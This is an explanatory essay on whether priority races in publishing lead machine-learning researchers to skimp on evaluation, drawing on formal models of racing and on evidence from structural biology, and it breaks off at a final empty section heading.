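# How priority races in academic publishing affect how thoroughly new machine-learning methods are evaluated

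## Credit for being first, and what a thorough evaluation contains

In science, priority is the credit for publishing a result first. Under a long-standing custom called the priority rule, the first team gets most of the credit for a result, and a team that reaches it independently a month later gets much less. Teams are in a priority race when they work on nearly the same result at the same time and each wants to publish first. Researchers say the losing team was scooped.

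A common worry about machine learning is that priority races make for careless papers, because a team that fears a rival publishes before it has properly tested its new method. This worry combines the claim that racing lowers the quality of research with the claim that machine-learning researchers often don't test new methods thoroughly. Either could be true without the other, since researchers have many other reasons to skip experiments.

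### Why being first matters so much

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic account of priority disputes in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957). The history of science is full of bitter quarrels over who came first, such as Newton's with Leibniz over the calculus. Merton concluded that vanity could not fully explain them, because many of the people involved were otherwise modest, and friends and compatriots with no discovery of their own at stake sometimes fought harder than the discoverers. He argued that science as an institution prizes originality, and that scientists who publish a finding give it away, since anybody may then use it. Recognition is the only property they keep in the work, and priority disputes are about who gets it. Merton also observed that heavy rewards for originality tempt some people to cut corners and a few to commit fraud.

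Careers depend on that recognition. Hiring committees and funders rarely have time to judge the research itself, so they look at where a researcher has published and how often the work is cited. Being first helps with both, because reviewers looking for novelty will be unimpressed by an idea another team has already posted, and later authors tend to cite whoever came first. The penalty for being scooped may be smaller than researchers fear. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races in structural biology and found that scooped teams keep a good part of the credit. But researchers act on the loss they expect, which is large for a doctoral student with one project and a year of funding left.

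### How machine learning publishes

Machine-learning researchers have a fast and a slow way to publish. The fast way is to post a paper, called a preprint, on arXiv, a free public server, before or without peer review. Volunteer moderators screen preprints, but referees don't review them. Each preprint carries a public date, which in practice settles who was first, so a team with a finished manuscript can claim priority within days.

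arXiv covers many sciences, and its traffic has grown enormously. It received 9,869 submissions in September 2016 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, who attributes part of the growth to AI tools that speed up research. On 1 October 2026 arXiv introduced a limit of two papers a month. The limit applies to the person who submits and not to every author, so large collaborations can get round it by taking turns, as telescoper (2026) pointed out on the blog *In the Dark*. A priority race needs only one paper, so the limit does little to slow it. The AI tools probably matter more, because a rival who can now do in weeks what used to take months is always potentially close.

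The slow clock is the conference calendar. In most sciences, journals accept submissions all year round. In machine learning the publications that count most for a career appear at a handful of yearly conferences with fixed deadlines. Three of the biggest are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Their current round looks like this:

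| Conference | Papers due | Authors see reviews | Decisions | Days from deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | 6 May 2026 | 22 July 2026 | 24 September 2026 | 141 |
| ICLR 2027 | 25 September 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 16 December 2026 | 82 |
| ICML 2027 | 22 January 2027 | not yet announced | 3 May 2027 | 101 |

A team that misses one of these deadlines waits four or five months for the next. A team that submits will probably be rejected, then have to revise and wait again, since acceptance rates at the main AI conferences generally run from 25% to 35%, according to *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025). Few people hold back a result that long when they can post a dated preprint for free. Over a quarter of the papers submitted to ICML in 2023 were on arXiv before the deadline, and over half were before the authors saw their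 reviews, according to *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025). For many papers, then, the headline number is public well before any reviewer has questioned it.

Reviewers can ask for more, and authors answer them in a short discussion period. ICLR planned two weeks for this in its current round, from 5 to 18 November 2026. It makes the whole exchange public, which is unusual among machine-learning conferences, according to *Hands-Off or Hands-On?* (2026). Conferences also ease the race a little by telling reviewers not to reject a paper for failing to beat contemporaneous work, meaning very recent papers.

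ICLR's organisers know that people rush. In the 2027 call for papers, the chairs tell experienced authors that "what we want most is your slow science", and advise newcomers who are unsure of their results to keep working and come back next year. This is good advice for researchers without a rival, but those who have one could lose credit for being first if they wait.

Deadlines also hurry researchers, even when they aren't racing anyone for priority. A team that drops three experiments on the night of 25 September may just want to make this year's conference. The paper would look the same if the team were racing a competitor, so it is very hard to blame racing for any particular thinly evaluated paper.

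### What sits behind a gain of 1.5 points

An attention layer lets a language model use information from the other words in a text as it processes each word. To see what a rushed team might leave out of an evaluation, suppose a team invents a new attention layer and puts it into a standard model. The new model scores 72.5% on a test, the same model with the ordinary layer scores 71.0%, and the team announces a gain of 1.5 points.

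The test is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If this one has 2,000 multiple-choice questions and the score is the percentage answered correctly, 1.5 points is 30 questions. The model with the ordinary layer is the baseline, the existing method that the team compares with its new one. The two models' scores are enough for a preprint, but they leave a great deal unknown.

**Chance.** Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the starting values of its internal numbers and the order in which it sees the data. A number called the seed fixes those choices. Change the seed, train again, and the score moves. Suppose the team had trained each version with five seeds and got these scores:

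- ordinary layer: 70.2, 70.8, 71.0, 71.9, 72.1 (average 71.2)
- new layer: 71.0, 71.3, 71.8, 72.4, 72.5 (average 71.8)

The average gain is 0.6 points, with a standard error (the usual measure of how far the average might be off by chance) of about 0.5. The announced gain of 1.5 came from comparing the best run of the new layer with the middle run of the old one. This can happen without cheating, because a team in a hurry stops after its first run of the new layer if that run happens to score 72.5.

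A new method can beat its baseline partly because it was tuned more. Every training run has settings to choose, such as how large a step the model takes each time it corrects itself. Suppose the team tried 20 settings for its own layer and kept the best, but ran the baseline once, with settings somebody else had published years earlier. Even if the settings made no difference, the best of 20 runs would score on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the typical run. The scores above have a standard deviation of around 0.7 points, so if the team picked its best run on the same benchmark it reports, luck alone would add about 1.3 points. This is nearly the whole announced gain. Without a matched baseline, one that gets the same tuning effort, data and computing power as the new method, a reader cannot tell whether the gain came from the new layer or from the extra tuning.

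**Which change did the work.** New methods seldom arrive alone. Say the team also trained its model for longer, under a new training schedule. An ablation is an experiment that removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Here it means filling in the two middle rows:

| Layer | Training schedule | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | old | 71.0 |
| new | old | 71.3 |
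| ordinary | new | 72.1 |
| new | new | 72.5 |

Across all four rows, the layer adds 0.3 or 0.4 points and the schedule adds 1.1 or 1.2. A paper that reports only the top and bottom rows credits the whole gain to the layer, and other teams then spend months building on the wrong idea. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that authors too often propose many tweaks without proper ablations. They added that such authors can seem to have done more work because they list several improvements, when in fact they did too little. They also granted that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that limited computing power can make it impractical. That seems right, since an ablation measures how much a part contributes but doesn't explain why it helps.

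Failure analysis is the study of where, how and why a method goes wrong. If a new model answers 30 more test questions correctly than the old one, it could have fixed 30 mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed 130 and introduced 100. If most of those 100 involve long documents, the new model has a serious weakness that will affect anyone who uses it on contracts or medical records. The score is the same in both cases, so someone has to read the wrong answers to tell them apart.

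Also, a gain on a benchmark of 2,000 multiple-choice questions may not carry over to writing code or translating. If the team tried six benchmarks and reported only the one where its layer did best, the reported gain is again partly luck.

These checks take much longer than producing the headline result. Suppose one training run ties up the team's machines for two days. The two runs behind the headline result took four days. Four more seeds for each version take 16 days, tuning the baseline as hard as the new method takes another 38, and the two missing ablation rows take four. Reading errors needs hardly any machine time but takes a week or two of somebody's attention. The total is a little over two months, nearly all of it after the team has the number it wants to announce. Most of this work would also not fit into a two-week discussion with reviewers. A company with twenty times the machines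 could do the computing in three days, so the same rival puts much more pressure on a small university group than on a large laboratory.

The unequal consequences are the best reason to suspect that a hurried team would cut evaluation first. But this argument rests on an invented example, and real teams may behave differently.

### The claim, taken apart

The claim that priority races thin out the evaluation of new machine-learning methods is really a chain of four, and it needs every link:

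1. Authors believe that a rival is close.
2. Because of that belief, they finish sooner than they otherwise would.
3. What they cut in order to finish sooner is evaluation.
4. Nobody repairs the gap later.

A priority race changes how fast a team works only if the team believes it has a rival. Two teams that don't know they are competing will behave as if there were no race, and a false rumour about a competitor can hurry people just as a true one can. A team that believes it has a rival may still not speed up. It might drop the project, turn to a neighbouring question, propose a joint paper, or even slow down because it thinks the second paper should be more careful. Or a conference deadline may already determine when it submits.

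Researchers racing to publish first can hurry without cutting back on evaluation. They work weekends, put other projects aside, write worse prose, or split the work in two and publish the first half now. All of this may be bad for them or their readers, but they still run the baseline comparisons.

An incomplete evaluation can be repaired in several ways. Authors can post a revised preprint with the missing seeds and ablations. Reviewers can insist on a matched baseline. Another team can do a re-run, a later study that repeats the published comparison with better controls. If any of these happened promptly and readers noticed, racing would cause little more than some months of confusion. But the incentives are poor, because a revised version gives its authors no new priority and a re-run is by definition second. The new arXiv limit of two papers a month could also discourage revisions slightly.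 telescoper could not tell from the announcement whether revised versions count towards the limit. If they do, adding the missing checks to an old paper uses up a slot that could have gone to a new one.

Different kinds of evidence bear on different links, and none covers the whole chain for machine learning:

| Kind of evidence | What researchers can test with it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
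| Formal models | whether self-interested authors would hurry and skimp under stated assumptions | whether real authors do |
| Field data and experiments from other sciences | whether more competition leads to faster and poorer work | whether machine learning behaves the same way |
| Interviews with computing researchers | whether authors fear rivals, and what they report cutting | whether their accounts are accurate |
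| Preprint dates | how early authors go public | why, and what they left out |
| Audits and re-runs of published methods | how thin the evaluation was, and whether anybody repaired it | whether a rival had anything to do with it |
| Changes in conference and journal rules | whether authors behave differently when the penalty for coming second shrinks | which other changes in the same period also played a part |

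The row on audits and re-runs is the easiest to over-read, because it is where machine learning has the most direct evidence. Finding a weak baseline doesn't show why it was weak. Lipton and Steinhardt guessed at several reasons papers fall short: complacency after rapid progress, the field's fast growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers, and rewards for short-term attention. They also suspected that authors add unnecessary complexity to satisfy reviewers who prize technical novelty. Of these, only the rewards for short-term attention come close to a priority race, and even those would affect an author with no competitors on the topic.

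## Formal models of the choice between speed and care

An author who believes a rival is close has to decide whether to publish now or do more work first. Economists and other modellers have worked out what an author who wants credit would choose, and what would make that author hurry more or less.

### One team with three options

Suppose a team has a new method and a main result. If it posts the paper now, the paper's quality is 0.6, where 1.0 means complete. One more month of running baselines and extra seeds would raise that to 0.8, and three more months would raise it to 1.0. Credit is proportional to quality, and a team that publishes second gets 40% of the credit it would have received for publishing first. Each month there is a fixed chance that a rival publishes. If one does, the team still finishes its planned work and receives the reduced credit.

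The expected credit is the quality, multiplied by the chance of still being first plus 0.4 times the chance of coming second. With a 10% monthly risk, the chance of still being first after three months is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729. The whole calculation looks like this:

| Monthly risk | Second-place share | Post now | Wait one month | Wait three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.8 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.75 | 1.0 × (0.729 + 0.271 × 0.4) = 0.84 |
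| 30% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.8 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 0.66 | 1.0 × (0.343 + 0.657 × 0.4) = 0.61 |
| 50% | 40% | 0.60 | 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.56 | 1.0 × (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.4) = 0.48 |
| 50% | 80% | 0.60 | 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72 | 1.0 × (0.125 + 0.875 × 0.8) = 0.83 |

At a 10% monthly risk of being scooped, the team should wait three months. At 30% it should wait one month, and at 50% it should post at once. The best choice changes at risks of about 20% and 42%. In the last row the risk is still 50%, but the team should do the full three months of work because the penalty for coming second is much smaller. If second place receives 80% of the credit, the team should wait even if it is certain to come second, because 80% of the credit for a complete paper is worth more than all of the credit for a paper of quality 0.6.

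The two shares in the table happen to be close to real figures. Hill and Stein (2025) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that scooped papers in structural biology receive 21% fewer citations. Scientists expected to lose 59%, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's research magazine. Citations are only part of credit, but a team that expects to keep 41% of its citations if scooped, when it would really keep 79%, could rush without good reason.

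### A model in which the rival is also choosing

The example treats the risk as a given number. But the risk comes from a rival who is making the same calculation, and it depends on how many people wanted to work on the problem to begin with. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, put both into one model. It goes like this:

1. Two scientists have the same idea at around the same time. Each decides how much to invest in getting the project started, for instance by collecting preliminary results. An investment of I gives a probability g(I) of a successful start, with diminishing returns.
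2. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing. This is the maturation time, m. Quality, Q(m), rises with m, quickly at first and then more and more slowly, towards a maximum of 1.
3. The project has a potential, P, which is what it would be worth if somebody did it perfectly. The finished work is worth P × Q(m).
4. Whoever finishes first gets a share a of that value, and whoever finishes second gets a smaller share b. Neither scientist can see the other's progress. Each believes that the other started at some moment within a window of length Δ before or after their own start, with every moment equally likely.

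Both scientists also prefer credit sooner to credit later, at a discount rate r. A scientist with no rival keeps working until

Q′(m) / Q(m) = r

where Q′(m) is the speed at which quality is still rising. In words, the scientist stops when another month would improve the work by no more than the month's delay costs. If r is 1% a month, that means working until a further month adds only 1%.

With a possible rival, the scientist stops earlier, when

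Q′(m) / Q(m) = r + g(a − b) / (Δ × [2a − g(a − b)])

The added term measures the expected loss from each month of delay due to the risk of coming second. It grows when a rival is more likely to have started (g is high), when the gap between first and second place is wide (a − b is large), and when rivals tend to start close together (Δ is small). If a = 1, b = 0.4, the rival has an 80% chance of being in the race, and the window is six months, the added term is about 5% a month, so the scientist publishes when another month of work would still improve the paper by about 6%.

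P, the importance of the problem, appears in neither condition, so it affects how early scientists publish only indirectly, through competition. A higher P makes the project more attractive, so both scientists invest more in starting it. Each is then more likely to face a rival, and both publish earlier. The most promising projects therefore reach the smallest fraction of their potential, even though good work matters most on them. An important project done badly may still be worth more than a less important one done well.

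If one scientist decides to publish a month sooner, the other's best response is to publish sooner too, but by less than a month, so the two settle on a date instead of cutting their time to zero. The formula fails if Δ is so small that two scientists who both started almost certainly did so together. They would then publish nearly worthless work under the formula, and one of them would do better to take the full time and gamble that the other never started.

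Hill and Stein compare scientists' choices with those of a planner who values knowledge regardless of who produces it. The planner would stop working on a project at the same point as a scientist with no competitors. The planner is as impatient as the scientists, so the model already accounts for the value of early results, and racing makes scientists stop sooner than the planner would.

The closest predecessor to Hill and Stein's model is *Researcher's Dilemma* by Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti (2017). In both models, researchers have ideas in private and decide how long to develop them before making them public. In *Researcher's Dilemma*, however, the winner takes everything and both researchers are in the race from the start. Hill and Stein added the decision to enter, which leads to their prediction about important problems. They also gave the runner-up a share, which the last row of the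 table above depends on.

In Bobtcheff and colleagues' model, one researcher can be better at discovery than the other, whereas Hill and Stein assume identical scientists. The faster discoverer also takes longer to develop ideas, probably because they face less risk of being scooped than their slower rival does. If this holds in machine learning, small groups racing against large laboratories would cut more of their evaluation than the laboratories do.

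### A simulation of copied habits

Both of these models assume that scientists reason carefully about their rivals. In *Improving the Reliability and Generalizability of Scientific Research*, Tiokhin (2018) got a similar result from a simulation that doesn't assume scientists reason at all. Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan published a later version of the simulation in 2021.

One model simulates 100 scientists, each with their own sample size that they use in every study. Larger samples take longer to collect but detect real effects more often, and every study also takes a fixed amount of time to set up. The first scientist to get a statistically significant result on a question scores a point, and the rivals move on to the next question. A scientist whose study finds no significant effect starts again. When these careers end, a new generation copies the old one's sample sizes with small random changes,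 copying high scorers more often. After 200 generations, the remaining sample sizes are the ones that won points.

Competition pushes scientists toward smaller samples. Suppose the true effect is small, and a study detects it 17% of the time with a sample of 50 and 41% of the time with a sample of 150. A scientist who uses samples of 50 can finish two studies before a scientist who uses 150 finishes one, and has a 31% chance of detecting the effect in at least one of them (1 − 0.83² = 0.31). A scientist who uses 150 and competes against seven such rivals has a 93% chance of losing the race before finishing one study (1 − 0.69⁷ = 0.93).

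Setup time reduces the advantage of small studies, because every study requires it, however small. Suppose a sample of 100 detects an even weaker effect 11% of the time and a sample of 300 detects it 23% of the time. With no setup time, a scientist who uses samples of 100 can run three studies in the time another runs one study of 300, and has a 30% chance of at least one success against the other's 23%. If each study takes 300 time units to set up, the small studies take 400 units each and the large ones 600. The first scientist then has a 21% chance of success after two studies and 800 units, while the second has a 23% chance after 600. Setup time therefore favors the more careful scientist, but everyone spends more time on setup, so the population as a whole finishes fewer studies.

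Scoop protection also softens the effect. In Tiokhin's model, scientists who lost a race could test the data they had collected so far and get some credit if the result was significant. Samples grew as long as studies had some start-up cost. Scientists with larger samples lose races more often, so they benefit most from this credit, and their partial data are more likely to give a significant result.

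Racing is not the only possible cause of thin papers. When start-up costs are zero, samples in the simulation shrink almost to nothing even without rivals, because many small studies produce more significant results than a few large ones. In an earlier model, from *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016), laboratories compete for jobs by number of publications, and extra effort lowers a laboratory's output. Poor methods spread in that model even though there is no race for any particular result. Either the pressure to publish first or the pressure to publish more would produce a machine-learning paper with one seed and an untuned baseline.

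*What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?* reports that one peer reviewer found the main results of the later version "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". The criticism is fair, because if careful work takes time and scientists lose points for coming second, careful scientists will lose points. The simulation also produced less obvious results, such as the effect of start-up costs. One result counts against a popular reform. When scientists could earn large rewards for negative results, samples got smaller, since a tiny study is a very easy way to get a negative result. Rewarding reports that an idea failed to beat the baseline could have the same effect in machine learning, unless somebody checked that the researchers had really tried to make the idea work.

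*Negative results in science* by Bobtcheff, Mariotti and Levy (2025) models two rivals who each receive evidence on whether a risky project will pay off. If the evidence is private, a rival's silence may mean that the rival has seen bad news, so each gathers more evidence before going ahead. Forcing everyone to disclose would remove that reason for caution. The paper concludes that policy should first address winner-takes-all competition and regulate disclosure only once competition is mild.

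### Whether machine learning fits the assumptions

Hill and Stein list the conditions a field must meet for their results to apply. Researchers must be able to tell in advance which projects have high potential, and they must agree on which ones do. Losing the race must carry a real penalty, and spending less time on a project must lower its quality.

Machine learning partly meets the requirement that researchers agree on which problems are valuable. They know that an attention layer that needs less compute would be useful, and they can see which scores to beat on public benchmarks. But most may think an entirely new kind of architecture is hopeless until it works. Hill and Stein expect their prediction to be weaker where researchers are searching for new lines of inquiry instead of choosing among known problems. The model therefore suggests that researchers race to improve designs that are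 already popular, for example with the second or third variant of a successful method, and that the first paper on an unusual idea probably faces less racing.

The penalty for coming second is harder to judge. Preprint dates settle who was first, but two teams working on faster attention will rarely build the same method, whereas two teams studying a protein are looking for the same structure. The slower machine-learning team can often present its method as a different one with a better score, or rely on conference rules about contemporaneous work. That would put machine learning nearer to the 80% row than the 40% row, though authors may fear an outcome closer to 40%.

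Hill and Stein say that more time improves quality when quality comes from steady effort, but may not when it comes from lucky breakthroughs. Evaluation is mostly steady effort, since each extra seed, ablation or tuned baseline takes a known amount of work and makes the paper more informative. But extra time improves evaluation only if authors spend it on evaluation. A team that spends three more months tuning its own method but not the baseline ends up with a bigger reported gain and a less trustworthy comparison.

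Authors in a hurry could also publish a smaller result, an option Hill and Stein leave out. *Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (2016), which models how scientists decide whether to join a race, describes earlier work in which the fear of losing a big race leads researchers to publish intermediate results for whatever credit they can get. A team could still test its smaller claim properly, and readers may lose nothing by getting a narrower paper sooner.

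### The case for racing, and who repairs a rushed paper

Competition can speed up discovery, and it encourages scientists to publish their findings, since unpublished results earn no credit. It also helps at the start of a project, when nobody knows whether the idea will work. If two teams each have an independent 50% chance of getting a project started, there is a 75% chance that at least one will. In Hill and Stein's model, once one team has started, a second team is only a drawback. They suggest letting the first team to start a project finish it without competition. Structural biologists once had a similar custom. A team that had grown crystals of a protein could announce it, and others would usually let that team solve the structure. The custom died out as the field grew.

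In the slides for *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein also warn that shrinking the reward for priority doesn't necessarily improve science. A smaller reward would presumably attract fewer people to hard problems.

The strongest defence of rushing is that later researchers can fix the result, but how good a defence this is depends on how much work the fix takes. Hill and Stein compare two cases. The ornithologist Charles Sibley published a survey of egg proteins from over 700 bird species in 1960. Had he rushed it out a year earlier with 350 species, somebody else could have added the rest without redoing any of his work. In the second case, a biologist can spend a year on a protein structure or rush out a blurrier one in six months. Anyone who then wants the sharper version has to grow new crystals and spend a full year, so the field spends 18 months on what could have taken 12. In practice,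 later teams did recover most of the quality that structural biology lost to racing, largely by starting over.

Machine learning has gaps of both kinds, and a lot depends on what the first team released:

| What the rushed paper lacks | Repair if code and trained model are public | Repair if they are not |
|---|---|---|
| Failure analysis | Read the model's wrong answers | Rebuild and train the model, then read its answers |
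| More seeds | Run the same code again | Rebuild the method from its description, then run it |
| A tuned baseline | Tune the baseline | Tune the baseline and guess at the test setup |
| Training data free of test questions | Clean the data and train again | Rebuild the method, clean the data and train |

With public code, the first three rows resemble the case of Sibley's birds, because the second team does the work the first team skipped and the field spends little more than it otherwise would have. The last row resembles the crystals, because the original training run is wasted. Closed code makes the other rows more like the crystals too, and it adds a problem that doesn't arise with protein structures. If a rebuilt method does worse than the paper reported, nobody can be sure whether the method is weak or the rebuild has a bug. For the largest models, a single training run can cost more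 than most universities can pay, so only the original company can repair the work.

The original author can nearly always make the repair most easily, because they have the code, the machines already set up and the half-finished runs. A preprint could work like the crystal announcement, establishing priority so that the team can do the remaining experiments without fear of being scooped. But by then the team has received most of the credit and its next project also has a rival, so it has less reason to finish those experiments.

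Other researchers have little incentive to correct poor work. *Position* (2025), which proposes a conference track for refutations and critiques in machine learning, relies partly on anecdote because peer-reviewed evidence about post-publication critiques is scarce. Replication may also not be enough to maintain standards. *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility* reports that bad methods spread in Smaldino and McElreath's model even when laboratories replicate one another's work.

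In *AI-Augmented Research* (2026), AI makes papers easier to write while the attention available for checking them stays the same, so each additional paper makes checking harder. Papers that come from the same AI also share its mistakes, and an AI reviewer that favours papers agreeing with its own answer will reject the ones that could have corrected it. *The Verification Bottleneck* (2026) adds that the effort research requires helps to distinguish good researchers from weak ones, and that reducing this effort lets weak researchers imitate good ones. This fits with Tiokhin's result on start-up costs, because a tool that lets a team set up a new project in an afternoon removes one of the deterrents to running many small, hasty studies.

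The same tools make experiments easier to re-run, an effect that has less weight in these two models. An AI agent can retrain a baseline with twenty settings overnight if the code is public. Someone still has to decide which of the month's papers are worth the machine time and get other researchers to notice the results.

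## Field data and experiments from other sciences

In most sciences it is hard to check whether racing scientists do worse work, because it requires measuring how well a project was done separately from how important it was. Citations don't separate the two, since a careless paper on a popular subject can be cited often. Structural biology is an exception, and Hill and Stein used it to test their model's predictions that the most important projects attract the most rivals, take the least time and produce the lowest-quality work.

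### A field where quality has a number

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, mostly by X-ray crystallography. A team grows crystals of a protein, which can take many attempts, and fires X-rays at them. It then fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Extra time helps at every stage, since growing better crystals gives sharper data and weeks of small adjustments bring the model closer to the data.

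Teams upload their finished structures to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven entries and held nearly 150,000 by 2018. Nearly all journals have required this since the late 1990s. The archive's software calculates or checks the quality scores of every structure, so authors have no way to inflate them. Hill and Stein combined three of these scores into one index:

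- Resolution is the size of the smallest detail that the X-ray data can show, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre). Below 1.5 ångströms, researchers can make out single atoms. Above 4, the positions of single atoms are meaningless. The average is 2.2.
- R-free measures how badly the model fits a tenth or so of the data, which the team sets aside and doesn't use for fitting. Zero is a perfect fit, and a random arrangement of atoms would get about 0.63.
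- Ramachandran outliers are places where the model bends the protein's backbone at an angle that real proteins hardly ever take. They are usually mistakes.

The archive also records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it uploaded the structure. The gap between the two dates shows roughly how long the team worked. It leaves out the time spent growing crystals, so the results on speed are less certain than those on quality.

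Uploaded structures stay hidden until the paper comes out, or for a year if no paper appears, so two teams can upload structures of the same protein without knowing about each other. Hill and Stein counted a race whenever the losing team had uploaded its structure before the winner's became public. By this definition, about 8% of the structures from ordinary laboratories were in a race.

They also estimated how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. For 20,434 proteins, they predicted how well cited the paper would be in its first three years, using facts that scientists could have known in advance, such as the organism, the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. The prediction accounts for only about 18% of the variation in actual citations, but scientists also have to choose projects by how promising they look at the time. Below, a high-potential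 protein is one at the 90th percentile of this prediction, and a low-potential protein is one at the 10th.

### Important proteins get worse structures

All three predictions held in the 16,215 structures from university and company laboratories. About 10% of high-potential proteins were in a race, compared with about 6% of low-potential ones. Low-potential structures typically took 1.8 years, and teams finished high-potential ones about two and a half months sooner. The high-potential structures were also about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality, which in resolution alone is a loss of roughly 0.35 ångströms.

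A loss of this size can matter for drug design. A blurry structure is often enough to learn what a protein does, but designing a drug to fit it requires a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better. About 35% of the structures from ordinary laboratories missed that threshold, and 45% missed the matching threshold for R-free. Drug developers seem to avoid poor structures, since the number of drugs aimed at a protein drops near both thresholds.

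Racing isn't the only possible explanation. Important proteins might be harder to solve, or careless scientists might be drawn to glamorous projects. Top general journals might also have reviewers who can't judge a structure, which two structural biologists, Brown and Ramaswamy, suggested in 2007 when they found that such journals published worse structures than specialist ones. Hill and Stein therefore repeated the comparison in several ways. The drop persisted among papers in the same journal, and it got smaller but didn't disappear in the others:

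| Structures compared | Drop in quality from low to high potential (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| All from university and company laboratories | 0.7 |
| The same, allowing for the protein's size | 0.6 |
| The same, within one lead scientist's projects | 0.5 |
| Structural-genomics groups only | 0.3 |
| Extra drop in ordinary laboratories beyond the structural-genomics groups | 0.4 |

The third row is evidence against the idea that careless scientists choose more important proteins, because the same scientist does worse work on those proteins. The difference in speed within one scientist's projects is less clear and could be due to chance.

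### Scientists who care less about being first

The last two rows of the table come from the most convincing comparison, which is between ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups. These groups are publicly funded consortia that set out to solve a wide variety of proteins for other researchers to use. They care much less about credit. Only 19% of their structures ever led to a paper, against 83% for ordinary laboratories. If important proteins are simply harder to solve, quality should fall with importance for both kinds of team, but if priority races are to blame, it should fall more steeply in ordinary laboratories.

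Ordinary laboratories and structural-genomics groups do about equally well on the least important proteins, but the gap between them grows with a protein's importance. Ordinary laboratories spend less time on more important proteins, while structural-genomics groups spend slightly more. The difference between these trends implies that competition makes ordinary laboratories finish a high-potential structure more than four months sooner and lowers its quality by about 0.4 standard deviations.

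Quality also falls with importance in the structural-genomics groups, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein suggest that these groups may race a little too, since they publish some papers, in which case the true effect of competition would be larger than 0.4. They also suggest that important proteins may be harder to solve in ways that their size doesn't show, in which case 0.4 is about right. Hill and Stein call 0.4 a conservative lower bound.

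That conclusion seems a little too confident. The comparison works only if difficulty rises with importance by the same amount for both kinds of team, and the teams are quite different. The structural-genomics groups work on smaller, simpler proteins and list about eight authors per structure, compared with four to five for ordinary laboratories. They also have more freedom to choose their proteins. If they tended to avoid the more difficult of the important proteins, the quality of their structures would fall less steeply with importance for a reason unrelated to racing.

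### The races themselves predict almost nothing

The evidence so far links quality to importance, with racing as the explanation. A more direct test compared structures that were in a race with structures that weren't. Raced structures scored 0.018 standard deviations lower, with a standard error of 0.028, so the difference is small and could easily be chance.

Hill and Stein argue that we should expect this, because scientists react to the chance of having a rival, while the archive records only whether one appeared.

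A hypothetical example shows how much this blurs the comparison. Suppose there are 1,000 important proteins, each with a 10% chance of a race, and 1,000 minor ones, each with a 6% chance. Suppose also that fear of rivals lowers the quality of every important structure by 0.4 standard deviations, whether or not a rival exists. There will be 160 races, 100 of them over important proteins. Important proteins make up 63% of the raced structures and 49% of the rest, so the raced structures are only about 0.05 standard deviations worse on average. A study with a standard error of 0.028 could easily miss a gap that small.

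The lack of correlation therefore neither refutes nor supports the claim that racing lowers quality. It does count against the narrower claim that scientists find out which of their proteins a rival is also studying and rush those.

Protein structures that teams raced to solve took about five months less to finish. Part of that difference is probably a selection effect, because the data include only the first structure that the archive released for each protein. When two teams raced, that structure came from the winner, and the faster team is more likely to win.

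To get around the problem, Hill and Stein looked for an instrument, meaning something that makes races more likely but has no other effect on quality. They used whether a protein comes from a human. Human proteins have medical uses, which attract more teams, and they are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Their structures are about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, and teams finish them about two months sooner. If the extra competition is the only reason for these differences, then competition lowers quality.

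This test assumes that human proteins differ from others only in how much competition they attract. Difficulty is unlikely to explain the lower quality of their structures, since human proteins are, if anything, a little smaller and simpler than others. But laboratories that study them may have different aims. Perhaps more of them want to know what the protein does, in which case they could stop at a blurrier structure even without a rival. The estimated effect also seems implausibly large. If a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race lowers quality by 0.2 standard deviations, a certain race would lower it by several standard deviations. Either the fear of rivals rises much more than the number of recorded races does, or human proteins differ in some other way. The first is plausible, since structural biologists think that rivals are far more common than the archive's records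 suggest. Still, the comparison with the structural-genomics groups is stronger evidence than this test.

### Later teams repaired most of the damage, at a price

Anyone can solve a protein's structure again and upload a better version. Hill and Stein estimated how good each structure would have been if a structural-genomics group had solved it, and compared that estimate with the best version uploaded since. For the most important proteins, the first structures fell short of the estimate by more than half a standard deviation, and later versions closed about 75% of that gap.

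The first better version of a structure took 3.1 years to appear on average, and the best one took 4.1 years. Each replacement usually meant starting over, at a cost of about $120,000. Between 18,963 and 54,816 repeat structures count as improvements, depending on the definition, and each could have cost from $80,000 to $160,000. That puts the total between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

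This range is only a rough guide to scale, as Hill and Stein say themselves. It may well be too high, because the calculation assumes that nobody would have needed the repeat structures if the first team had taken its time. Some would surely have appeared anyway, as equipment improved and laboratories solved the same protein again to study how it binds to a new drug. But the range also excludes whatever drug developers and other researchers lost during the three or four years when only the poor version existed.

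Hill told Kellogg Insight that the first results in the most competitive races are "a little sketchier than we might want", but that important proteins attract enough attention for somebody to improve their structures. That probably depends on the archive, where anyone can look up the quality of a structure and see whether it needs redoing. In a field without such scores, researchers would first have to discover that a popular result was weak.

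### Asking scientists what they would do

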